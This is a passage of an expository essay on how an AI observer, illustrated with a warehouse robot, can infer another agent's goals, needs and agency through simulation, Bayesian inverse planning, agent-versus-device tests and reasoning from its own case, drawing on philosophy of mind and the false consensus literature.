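# How an AI system can infer another agent's goals and needs, from its own case and from observed behaviour

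## The problem and the two ways of approaching it

Goal inference means working out from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to achieve. People do this with one another all day, mostly without noticing, and philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how. Engineers who build robots and other artificial agents face the same task, because a machine that works with or against other agents can observe their movements but must infer their goals. A closely related task is working out what another agent needs, such as energy or repair.

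An observer can infer another agent's goals or needs in two broad ways. It can start from itself and ask what it would want or lack if it behaved that way. Or it can build a model of how goals produce behaviour and run it backwards to infer the goal from the behaviour.

In an invented example, a warehouse robot, the observer, stands at the west end of a corridor. A machine of an unfamiliar make, the observed agent, rolls slowly past it, heading east. Halfway along the corridor is a storeroom door, and at the far end are a charging dock and, next to it, the gate of a loading bay. The observer runs on a battery too, and it slows down when the battery gets low. The observer can carry on with its own work, clear the way, or help, for example by towing the machine or calling a technician. To choose well, it has to decide what the machine is trying to do and whether the machine needs anything.

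### Four things the observer might want to know

The observer might want to know the machine's next action, its goal, its need, or the belief behind its action. A goal is the state or outcome that the behaviour is directed at, such as being at the dock. A need is a gap between an internal variable, such as stored energy, and the level at which the machine functions well. A belief here is only the information, true or false, on which the machine acts, for instance that the dock is free. These definitions apply whether or not the machine has experiences.

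It is easy to confuse predicting an agent's behaviour with identifying its goal, but an observer can predict well and still be wrong about the goal. Suppose the observer in the corridor example decides that the machine is heading for the loading bay when it is actually heading for the dock. The observer will still predict almost every move correctly, because both destinations are at the same end of the corridor.

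Suppose the observer correctly infers that the machine's goal is to reach the dock, but wrongly concludes that its battery is low. The battery is full, and the machine is bringing a replacement cable to the dock. Towing it there would not help much. The observer can also get the need right and the goal wrong. Suppose the battery is nearly flat, but the machine has instructions to drop a parcel at the bay before charging. If the observer notices the flat battery, infers that the machine is heading for the dock, and tows it there, the parcel will miss its truck.

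An observer can also mispredict what a machine will do because it is wrong about the machine's beliefs. Suppose the dock lost power this morning, and the observer knows this but the machine does not. The observer has correctly inferred that the machine is low on charge and wants to reach the dock. But it assumes the machine also knows about the power loss, so it predicts that the machine will turn round and look for another dock. Instead, the machine keeps heading for the dock that has no power.

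Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, discusses a case with the same structure. You see someone put her treasure in one place, and you know it has since been moved to another. If you were planning to steal it, you would go to the new place. To predict where she will look, you have to plan without using your knowledge of the move, which amounts to treating her as ignorant of it. To treat her as having a false belief, you also have to plan as if the treasure were still where she left it.

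### States, policies, planners and Bayes' rule

A state, written s, is a description of the situation at one moment: where the machine is, what it carries, how much charge it has left. An action, written a, is one thing the machine can do there, such as rolling a metre east. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks actions in each situation. Chance may enter into the choice, so the notation uses a probability:

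π(a | s) = the probability that the agent takes action a in state s

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each step an agent can take, and it serves to represent the agent's goals:

R(s, a) = the number assigned to taking action a in state s

The goal of reaching a dock can be written as a reward function that scores −1 for every step on the way and 0 for standing at the dock. An agent that seeks the highest total will take the shortest route. A reward function can also express how the agent should travel, which a destination alone cannot. For example, a penalty of 5 for every bump against a wall gives the agent a reason to drive carefully on its way to the dock.

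A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy:

π = p(R)

A planner need not be rational. One planner might compare all the routes and pick the best, while another might follow a line painted on the floor or turn the wrong way one time in ten. These planners will behave differently even with the same reward function, so behaviour alone is evidence about the reward function and the planner together.

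Needs have a notation of their own. Write h for the present level of an internal variable and h* for its set point, the level that the agent acts to maintain. If the agent also functions well at that level, then

need = h* − h

If a machine's set point is 80 per cent charge and its present charge is 20 per cent, its need is 60 percentage points.

The observer sees some of the states and some of the actions. It does not see π, R, p or h, so it has to reason from effects back to causes. Bayes' rule says how. Take how plausible each goal was beforehand, multiply by how likely the observed action would be if the agent had that goal, and divide by the total over all the candidate goals:

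Pr(g | a) = Pr(a | g) · Pr(g) / Σ Pr(a | g′) · Pr(g′), where the sum runs over every candidate goal g′

This example applies the rule to the corridor, using invented numbers. Most machines that come this way stop at the storeroom, so the observer starts with probabilities of 0.50 for the storeroom, 0.30 for the dock and 0.20 for the bay. The machine then rolls past the storeroom door.

| Candidate goal | Probability before | Chance of passing the door, given this goal | Product | Probability after |
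|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Dock | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Loading bay | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 0.50, and dividing each by 0.50 gives the last column. The storeroom goes from the most likely destination to an unlikely one. The probabilities of the dock and the bay stay in their original 3 to 2 ratio, because a machine heading for either is equally likely to pass the door. Watching it travel further along the same straight corridor will not change that ratio.

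The numbers in the middle column come from the observer's behavioural model, which is its assumption about how reward functions relate to behaviour. The two approaches differ mainly in where the observer gets that assumption.

### Starting from one's own case

An observer that reasons from its own case thinks roughly this: "When I crawl past the storeroom towards the far end, I am nearly always low on charge and heading for the dock, so this machine probably is too."

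This reasoning descends from the argument from analogy, which philosophers used to address the larger question of how anyone knows that other people have minds at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* presents John Stuart Mill's 1865 version, which gives two grounds for concluding that other people probably have feelings. First, they have bodies like mine, and I know from my own case that having such a body is a condition of having feelings. Second, they behave in ways that I know, from my own case, are caused by feelings.

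Critics found three faults with this argument. Nobody can check its conclusion, even in principle, because nobody can be someone else. It generalises from a single case. Norman Malcolm, drawing on Wittgenstein, rejected the premise that people learn what thoughts and feelings are from their own case.

Being unable to check the conclusion matters less in a warehouse, where a technician can measure a robot's battery. Generalising from a single case is a more serious problem. One defence, which A. J. Ayer gave, is that a single life contains countless pairings of mental state and behaviour, in many different contexts. From such pairings a robot could learn that low charge reliably slows it down, but not that other machines work the same way.

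Alec Hyslop's version of the argument is more useful here. He warns against reasoning from like effects to like causes, because the same behaviour in someone else may have a different cause. The safe principle is that like causes have like effects. If the machine has the same model of battery and motor controller as the observer, low charge should slow it as it slows the observer. Crawling by itself is weak evidence of a flat battery, since some machines always move that slowly.

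In the 1980s, the question of how we read other people's minds joined the older question of whether they have minds. Jane Heal and Gordon independently proposed simulation theory as an answer in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became an early and influential defender of it. Simulation means running one's own decision process on another agent's situation to explain or predict its actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with a game of chess. To guess an opponent's next move, a player imagines being in her place, feeds her beliefs and goals into the player's own decision-making, and attributes the resulting decision to her. The player needs no general knowledge of how people's minds work, because the player's own decision-making produces the prediction.

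Simulation theorists disagree about what else has to happen. In Goldman's account, the simulator first enters a simulated state, then recognises by introspection what kind of state it is, and finally judges that the other person is in a state of that kind. Gordon thinks most of this is unnecessary. In his account, we use the facts and preferences from our own planning for other people too, and we label whose they are only when this default fails.

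The warehouse robot's choice depends on how it will use the answer. If it only needs to keep out of the machine's way, it can plan from the machine's position without recording anything about its condition. To decide whether to help, the robot needs something like Goldman's final judgement: *that machine* is low on charge.

Gordon, in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, distinguishes two meanings of "projection". Projecting *onto* someone means imposing one's own way of seeing things on them, while projecting *into* their situation means imagining it from a perspective that is not one's own. The observer projects onto the machine when it charges at 20 per cent and therefore assumes that the machine does too, or when it knows about the power cut and therefore assumes that the machine also knows. It projects into the machine's situation when it works out what the machine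 can see from its position, low down behind a stack of pallets that hides the dock's warning light.

Imagining itself behind the pallets may still not be enough, because the observer keeps its own errands and charging threshold. Gordon distinguishes simulating oneself in the other's situation from simulating the other in that situation. He compares the second to what actors do when they become their characters. For the robot, this second kind of simulation would mean taking on the other machine's load, wheels and errands as well as its position.

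Gordon argues that simulation begins with projection onto another and should end, after a series of corrections, with projection into the other. The interpreter starts with its own beliefs and desires and changes them where its predictions fail. Discarding them all would be wasteful, because the other person probably shares some of them. If there is a puddle in a walker's path, for example, the walker probably sees it too and would also rather stay dry. But an interpreter that never changed them couldn't understand anyone who differs from it.

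He makes an exception for bodily states. If we assumed that other people are in pain or hungry whenever we are, we would be unlikely to be right, and he suggests that infants learn not to attribute their own bodily states to others. This exception matters for inferring needs, because an observer at 15 per cent charge can't tell from its own charge how much the other machine has. But the link between low charge and slow travel might hold for both machines, provided that they share the relevant parts.

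### Starting from a model of how goals produce behaviour

In the other approach, the observer works out how the machine would move under each possible goal, then chooses the goal that best explains the observed movement. The observer does not need to resemble the machine.

In the debate about other minds, the corresponding position is inference to the best explanation. Robert Pargetter argued in 1984 that we may believe in other people's mental states, as scientists believe in electrons, because they explain what we observe better than the alternatives do. Defenders see it as an advantage that the argument extends to animals and to people who behave or think very differently from us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Melnyk objected that outward behaviour is not enough without what we know from our own case, and he thought that a complete answer might have to combine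 several approaches.

The psychological counterpart is the theory theory. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Folk Psychology as a Model*, it holds that we interpret one another using a theory of how minds work. The developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman defended it against the simulationists in a 1992 paper, arguing that the child's understanding of mind really is a theory.

The 2009 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) uses the loss of a credit card to illustrate the sort of law such a theory would contain. If a person believes something bad will happen unless she acts, wants to avoid it, and does not expect acting to cause anything worse, then, other things being equal, she will probably act. A similar law for a warehouse would be that a machine whose goal is to reach the dock, and which believes a corridor leads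 there, will probably roll down that corridor.

Simulationists reply that we don't need a separate store of such laws, because our own thinking already conforms to them and we can use it directly as a model of how others think. This has some force as an argument about economy, but it holds only for beings that reason as the observer does, and a robot cannot assume that about a machine of unknown design.

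Laws of this kind also don't provide the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, complains that the traditional accounts explain only qualitative patterns, and that anyone who wants predictions from them has to rely on the very intuitions the theory should explain. He replaces the laws with mathematical models of approximately rational planning and inverts these models with Bayes' rule. He infers goals alone with a Markov decision process, a standard description of states, actions and rewards in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. He uses a version in which the agent cannot see the whole state to infer goals and beliefs together, and a version with several players for agents that chase or flee from each other.

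Baker tested the models by showing people agents moving in simple two-dimensional scenes and comparing the viewers' judgements with the models' output. He reports a close match. He claims that observers expect roughly rational behaviour and explain what they see accordingly, not that people always plan rationally. His experiments are evidence about how humans attribute goals, but they don't establish whether those attributions are correct, which is what matters for the warehouse robot.

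### A simulation is also a model

In practice the approaches combine. To fill in the middle column of the table, the observer writes down a reward function for each candidate goal and passes it through a planner to get a policy. It then calculates how probable each policy makes the action it saw and puts the result into Bayes' rule. Only the planner has to differ between the approaches. A simulating observer uses its own planner, while a theorising observer uses one that someone has written, or that it has learnt, to describe the other agent.

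The 2009 encyclopedia entry similarly describes simulation as using one's own control system as a "manipulable model" of others. Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum built their account on the theory theory but acknowledged in 2009 that a simulation account would fit their data equally well, as Gordon notes. Their method, which they call inverse planning, inverts a model of planning. In Self Other-Modeling, by contrast, an observer uses its own policy to explain another agent's actions.

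Gordon thinks the difference matters for human brains, because reusing a planner one already has avoids having to build and store a theory of planners. He also points to experiments in which watching someone else's movement interferes with making one's own, and interferes more when the watched movement has a visible goal. This suggests that the two tasks compete for the same machinery. If he is right about people, reuse takes fewer resources and may be what brains do, but it doesn't follow that reuse gives more accurate answers than a separate model would.

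Simulation and theory are even harder to tell apart in an artificial observer, because an engineer can copy the observer's planner and edit the copy to match an unfamiliar machine. If that machine turns out to follow painted lines, the engineer replaces the copy's route-finding with line-following. After enough such edits, the copy is a theory of the other machine, even though it started as a simulation.

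Whichever planner the observer uses, the sum in Bayes' rule includes only candidate goals, so the observer can't consider the possibility that what it is watching has no goal. If an empty cart rolled down a sloping floor past the storeroom door, the observer would still assign a 54 per cent probability to the dock being its goal.

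## Deciding whether the observed system has goals

An observer that considers only goals will always find one that fits, because for any series of movements, someone can write a reward function that scores 1 for exactly those movements and 0 for everything else. Adding more goals to the observer's list would therefore not have prevented its mistake about the empty cart. It also needs hypotheses in which the thing moves without a goal, and it needs them before it asks which goal is right.

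Seeing a goal where there is none and missing one that exists can both lead to bad decisions. An observer that thinks a runaway cart is trying to reach the dock will clear the way for it instead of stopping it. If the observer mistakes a machine on an errand for a runaway cart, it may park across the machine's path and fail to predict that the machine will go round.

### Predicting from physics, design or goals

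*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three stances for predicting what a system will do, using a chess-playing computer as the example. A repairer would take the physical stance, working from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. A programmer would take the design stance, assuming that each part performs its function and following the program step by step. An opponent does best with the intentional stance, assuming that the machine has certain information and goals and expecting it to make the most reasonable move, because even the designers of a good chess program can't follow its calculations.

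On Dennett's account, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for predicting it. He thinks it is a mistake to worry about whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, since a player who instead speaks of stored information and goal specifications will make the same predictions. The intentional stance is useful when there is reason to think the system is well designed for its goals and the other stances are impractical. The cart meets neither condition, because nobody designed it to find its own way to the dock and we can predict its path from the slope of the floor.

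The intentional stance can also work for systems that are nothing like the observer. Dennett imagines visitors to a distant planet who find things that move about, multiply and react to events. If natural selection has shaped these creatures, the visitors can work out what endangers and what sustains their bodies, and from this which goals would suit them. The visitors use their own concepts of rationality, perception and action, but they don't assume that the creatures share their tastes. An observer can likewise suppose that a strange machine has goals without assuming that the machine shares the observer's goals. If the machine was manufactured, the observer could infer its goals from the job it was built for instead of from what it needs to survive.

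A thermostat is a harder case. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett says that taking the intentional stance towards one would mean crediting it with a perception that the room is colder than 65 degrees, a desire for 65 degrees, and a belief that closing its switch will warm the room. His "unity condition" is met when such an explanation connects behaviours that a mechanical description would leave unconnected. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many stimuli, and physiology is unlikely to show what these behaviours have in common. In a simple thermostat, one mechanism explains every case. A machine is more like the animal if it reaches the dock from three directions, queues when the dock is busy, and tries another when the dock is out of order.

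### Weighing agents against devices

To turn this idea into a probability, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) defines two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that turns the history of inputs and outputs into probabilities for the next output. An agent description names a function that the system optimises. The same object can have both, so the paper compares how well and how briefly each accounts for the object's behaviour. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights when described as a device, but its agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short.

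The method has four steps:

1. List the possible devices and give each a prior weight w_d, so that the weights add up to 1. Calculate how probable each device makes the observed actions y, given the observed inputs x, and take the weighted sum: M_d = Σ w_d · d(y | x).
2. List the possible reward functions. For each one, u, work out the best action in every situation. Assume that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise, and average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so that the observer need not know how reliable the agent is. If there are A possible actions, each situation has a single best one, and the agent took it k times out of T, the average is π_u = 1 / [(A − 1)^(T−k) · (T + 1) · C(T, k)], where C(T, k) is the number of ways of choosing k moves out of T.
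3. Take the weighted sum over the reward functions: M_g = Σ w_u · π_u.
4. Give agents and devices a prior probability of one half each and apply Bayes' rule: Pr(agent | y, x) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that an experimenter steers through a small maze containing four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses covered four goals, one for each balloon. The device hypotheses could respond only to the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 situations and about 10^14 possible fixed rules. The scores below are negative logarithms of the probability that each set of hypotheses gave to the triangle's path, so lower is better. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

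| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Favoured description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
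| Makes 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92%) |

The wasteful trip to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and few simple reactions would lead there. The calculation classifies the wall-follower as a device, but it tested only the four goals on the list, which did not include avoiding walls, a goal one might attribute to the wall-follower.

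For the path that changes direction midway, the experimenters used an agent model that can switch goals. An agent model with one fixed goal scored 92.14, worse than the device model's 64.49, so an observer that did not allow for changes of goal would have called the triangle a device.

On the random path, a rule that picks each direction a quarter of the time would have scored 138.6, better than either the devices or the agents. The 92 per cent therefore means only that the devices explained the path better than the agents did, though both explained it badly.

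### How the list of devices changes the answer

In an invented example, a machine that is already travelling right across an open floor makes five more moves to the right. The observer considers 16 equally likely goals, only one of which lies in that direction, and assumes that an agent moves towards its goal with probability 0.9. The agent hypothesis then has a likelihood of 0.9^5 / 16, or about 0.037. The other 15 goals add almost nothing, because under any of them the machine would have had to make five mistakes in a row.

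Agents and devices start with equal prior probability, but the result depends on which devices the observer admits:

| Devices admitted | Likelihood of the five moves | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| One that moves at random in four directions | 0.25^5 ≈ 0.001 | 97% |
| One that tends to repeat what it has done before | 1/56 ≈ 0.018 | 67% |
| A set in which "always go right" has weight 1/8 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 23% |

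The middle row uses the formula that Orseau and colleagues apply to each situation a device can encounter. Each direction starts with a probability of 1/4, which rises each time the machine repeats that move, so five moves to the right have a probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 = 1/56. In the last row, the rule "always go right" predicts the moves with certainty, so only its prior weight lowers its probability.

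Watching for longer does not necessarily help. After five more moves to the right, the probability of an agent in the last row would fall from 23 to 15 per cent, because an imperfect agent sometimes strays, so five more moves without a mistake fit the fixed rule better. If a pallet then blocks the way and the machine goes round it, the rule "always go right" is ruled out, and the probability of an agent rises above 99 per cent if the only other candidate is a device that moves at random. It would fall again if the observer added a device that steers round obstacles.

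The weights can be based on description length. Orseau and colleagues consider giving a device whose program is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a three-bit program gets a weight of 1/8. But if programs can run for any length of time, one of them will be a general planner that takes a goal as input. Every agent can then also be described as a device, with a program that is longer than the agent's description by a fixed number of bits. A prior that penalises slow programs avoids this but favours agents, because it doesn't count the time they spend planning, and Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising agents to compensate. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power.

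### Changing what the actions achieve

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this method. First, when a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between left and right, naming a goal can't shorten the description of its behaviour. Second, the method considers only what the system actually did, so an observer using it may mistake a lucky fit for a goal. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe stops water very well, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

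"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In its example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30.

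If the experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, these probabilities swap. A mouse that wants the cheese should start choosing left once it has learnt about the change over repeated trials. It should also switch if the experimenter leaves the odds of where the cheese is as they were, but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four. If the experimenter makes both changes at once, right is again the better choice, so the experimenter learns nothing if the mouse keeps going right. This is why Kenton and colleagues change one mechanism at a time and hold the others fixed.

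Cutting a variable off from its consequences helps separate ends from means. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. A similar check rules out systems that respond to a change for some other reason. The empty cart would roll back if someone tilted the warehouse floor the other way, but it would do so even if rolling had no further effect on anything, and moving the dock wouldn't change how it rolls.

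A thermostat fails this test because it doesn't adapt when its actions start having different effects. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) the same way. The trained policy is frozen and won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy if the actions had had different effects during training.

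The test is useful for the warehouse robot because it shows where predictions based on a machine's goal will fail. A machine with a frozen policy may reach the dock reliably and drive round every pallet, and its goal will predict its route well under conditions like those of its training. But if someone moves the dock, the machine may keep driving to the old location.

A system with goals may not respond to a change because it hasn't learned of it, so unchanged behaviour doesn't show that the system lacks goals. For the test to be informative, the system must be able to learn of the change, and the change must matter enough to alter its best policy. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure for identifying agents recovers the correct structure under five assumptions, one of which is that agents always choose what maximises their expected reward. Another rules out separate agents with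 a shared goal. When a human and a robot have the same reward function, the procedure merges them into one agent, and it could do the same to two warehouse machines working on the same order.

### Whether there is a fact to find

The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese but keeps the mouse's position, the procedure will label the position as the thing the mouse values. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement about agency depends on choices like this. They define agency by four conditions: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to them. Each condition, they argue, depends on a prior choice, and together these choices form a reference frame.

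Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a frame, meaning the choices an observer makes in describing it. One choice is where the system ends. A stick in a person's hand may or may not count as part of the person, depending on what they are doing with it. Which system is the source of an action depends on the choice of causal variables. The observer also needs a principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones, because a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Whether a fixed policy adapts depends on whether adapting only requires different outputs for different inputs or requires the policy itself to change. The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof,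 to later work.

Measuring goals raises related problems. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores how goal-directed a system is instead of deciding whether it has goals. For each level of success an agent could reach, it takes the most random policy that reaches that level, then measures how well these policies predict the observed behaviour. In a maze with cheese, a mouse that moves at random scores lowest, and one that always takes the single best route to the cheese scores highest. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) consider the maze without cheese. Every route is then equally good, so all behaviour scores zero, even though the mouse may still be looking for cheese. The same problem would arise for a machine searching for a dock in a building that has none. They conclude that such scores measure how well a formal model fits a system, not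 an objective property of the system, and they see similar difficulties in probing a model's internal activations for goals.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But this objection only restates an implication that defenders of frame-dependence already accept.

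A better reply is that an answer can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. In the example of the five moves, the agent's probability ranged from 23 to 97 per cent across the lists of devices, but each list fixed a single figure. The lists also lead to different predictions about the next pallet, so the observer can compare them by watching what happens there. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing frames, but leave open which principles are defensible. The warehouse robot has to avoid or help a particular machine in the next few minutes, which narrows its choice of frame considerably.

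### Asking for evidence about the mechanism

Kagan and colleagues want to settle the matter by how a system processes information, because outward behaviour can mislead in both directions. The best poker player can lose through bad luck, and systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. They sort systems into three classes, where I is the input, R the output and T the rule that connects them, leaving out random noise:

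- **Class I** systems have no memory and only scale their input: R(t) = α(t) · I(t), where the factor α does not depend on the input.
- **Class II** systems can have an internal state that carries traces of past inputs, but the rule stays fixed: R(t) = T[I(t)].
- **Class III** systems change the rule itself in response to their own earlier outputs: R(t) = T_t[I(t)], with T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R(t)), where G is the rule for updating the rule.

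They hold that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that not every Class III system is one. To illustrate this, they simulated a thermostat switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages) and a memristor with added adaptation. They fed each a regular wave and plotted output against input. The thermostat switch gave two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, which indicates memory, and the adaptive one traced a loop that slowly drifted, which indicates a changing rule.

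An adaptive circuit component therefore meets the condition, while a trained Go network with fixed weights would not, even though an opponent can best predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win. The classes are also less clear-cut than the equations suggest. Kagan and colleagues put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I and thermostats with feedback control in Class II. The drift in the adaptive memristor comes from two slow variables that themselves follow fixed equations. If we count these variables as part of the internal state, the component follows a fixed rule with a longer memory and belongs in Class II. Abel and colleagues describe the same dependence on a prior choice for adaptation. The evidence from these simulations is also still behavioural, since it came from controlling the input and watching the output, although this is a much better test than passive watching.

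*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) answers the demand for mechanism more directly. A critic may say that it is useful to talk as if a machine were an agent, but that the machine only runs an algorithm. The paper replies that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of ascribing agency is at least good evidence that the machine really is an agent. This reply does not work against someone who rejects that criterion, as Kagan and colleagues do. The warehouse robot can leave the dispute open, because it only needs to know whether assuming a goal improves its predictions, and which changes would make that assumption stop helping.

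An observer that decides the machine has no goals still has to find out whether it needs anything. A carrier that only follows a painted line will stop in the corridor when its battery runs out, and towing it to the charging dock would help it as much as it would help a machine that was trying to get there.

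## How much one's own case says about another's

An observer that encounters an unfamiliar machine already knows the preferences of one agent, itself. Although critics of the argument from analogy objected to generalising from a single case, that case is evidence about the machine's preferences, and the observer can use probability theory to calculate how much weight to give it.

### One's own preference as a sample of one

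In an invented example, a heated aisle and an unheated aisle connect the same two points in the warehouse. The observer prefers the unheated aisle because its motors run better when cool. It is trying to predict whether the next machine it meets will prefer that aisle too.

Let θ be the share of machines that prefer the unheated aisle, and suppose the observer initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its own preference for that aisle then makes high values of θ more plausible than low ones, because a randomly chosen machine is more likely to prefer the unheated aisle if most machines do.

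Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, work through the same calculation with an urn of 100 chips, each of them red or blue. There are 101 possible mixtures, and each starts with a probability of 1/101, or 0.0099. When someone draws a blue chip, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the mixture with 80 blue chips to 0.0099 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.0158, and the all-red mixture drops to zero. To get the chance that the next chip is blue, multiply each mixture's new probability by its share of blue chips and add up the results. The answer is 0.67. For a continuous θ it is exactly

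Pr(next agent shares the preference | the observer has it) = ∫ θ · 2θ dθ = 2/3, taken from 0 to 1

An observer without the preference would get 1/3. If the observer has also watched n other machines, and k of them share its preference, the figure becomes

(k + 2) / (n + 3)

This is the standard formula for a sample, (k + 1)/(n + 2), with the observer added to both counts. Suppose the observer prefers the unheated aisle and has watched eight machines choose, only one of which took that aisle. The probability that the next machine will prefer the unheated aisle is 3/11, or 27 per cent. Without the observer's own case, it would be 2/10, or 20 per cent. If the observer had preferred the heated aisle, it would be 2/11, or 18 per cent. The observer's own preference shifts the estimate by 1/(n + 3), which is 33 percentage points when it has seen no other machines, 9 points after eight machines and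 1 point after 97.

The figure of 2/3 also depends on the observer knowing nothing about θ beforehand. An observer with earlier knowledge can express it as two imaginary counts, a for machines with the preference and b for machines without it. The formula then becomes (a + k + 1)/(a + b + n + 1). Setting both counts to 1 gives the uniform case. Values below 1 represent a belief that either nearly all machines have the preference or nearly all lack it.

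| What the observer believes beforehand | a and b | If it has the preference | If it lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share is equally likely | 1 and 1 | 67% | 33% |
| About half of all machines have it | 11 and 11 | 52% | 48% |
| Nearly all have it or nearly none do | 0.1 and 0.1 | 92% | 8% |

The last row applies to a fleet whose machines all run the same software, where one's own case is nearly conclusive evidence about another's. It provides almost no evidence in a population already known to be evenly split.

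### Which population the sample comes from

All of this assumes that the observer and the observed agent come from the same population, so that the observer is as good a sample of it as anyone else. That assumption fails for a robot among human workers. Suppose the eight agents in the example were people and the robot wants to predict a ninth person. The right figure is 20 per cent, which leaves out the robot's own preference, because that preference comes from its motors and people don't have motors.

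The mistake gets worse if the robot belongs to a large fleet. Suppose it knows of 50 other robots of its own model, all of which prefer the unheated aisle. The formula then gives a probability of 52/53, or 98 per cent, that the next agent will prefer it too. That prediction is sound for another robot of the same model but worthless for a forklift driver in a T-shirt, because the preferences of all 51 robots come from a single design decision.

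Often the observer won't know whether it shares a population with the other agent. It can then assign a probability q to the two being alike in whatever produces this preference. If they are not alike, its own case tells it nothing and the figure stays at one half:

Pr = q · 2/3 + (1 − q) · 1/2

With q = 0.5 this gives 58 per cent, and with q = 0.1 it gives 52. Each preference has its own value of q, even within a single agent. A robot and a forklift driver respond differently to cold, but both have reason to avoid a falling pallet, since it would harm either of them.

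### How people use their own case

People treat their own choices as evidence about others. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk round the campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Each student agreed or refused, then estimated what percentage of others would agree. Forty-eight students (60 per cent) agreed. The average estimate was 62 per cent among those who agreed and 33 per cent among those who refused.

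In another of their experiments, 320 students each read one of four stories, on topics such as a speeding fine or a television commercial, and said what they and their peers would do. Averaged over the stories, students who chose the first option thought 66 per cent of their peers would choose it, while students who chose the second thought 49 per cent would choose the first.

Ross and colleagues called this a *false* consensus because the two groups' estimates could not both be right. They also found a related bias: students who had refused to wear the board drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who had agreed than about someone who had refused. Those who had agreed showed no such tendency. A warehouse robot could make the same error if it treated every route it would not have taken as a sign of some special goal.

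FORRT's *False Consensus Effect* reports that a 1985 meta-analysis found no statistical evidence that the gap is larger when people choose first and estimate afterwards. It should be larger in that order if the students were justifying what they had just done by describing it as normal.

In 1989 Robyn Dawes defended the students by reanalysing the 1977 data. As Krueger and Clement explain, he argued that people are right to think their own choices are common, because even a sample of one should affect an estimate substantially. The sandwich-board figures are close to the 2/3 and 1/3 that the formula gives. Someone who refuses can reason well from the available evidence and still be wrong by 27 points, as the refusers were.

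But the students had lived among other students and presumably knew something about them, unlike someone facing an urn of unknown contents. If the students were reasoning from samples, information about other people should have shrunk the gap between the groups. Krueger and Clement tested this in three experiments.

In the first, 122 students said whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality inventory and estimated how many people would agree. For every statement, the students who agreed with it gave a higher average estimate than those who didn't. Neither warning students about the bias nor showing them the correct percentage after every answer reduced it.

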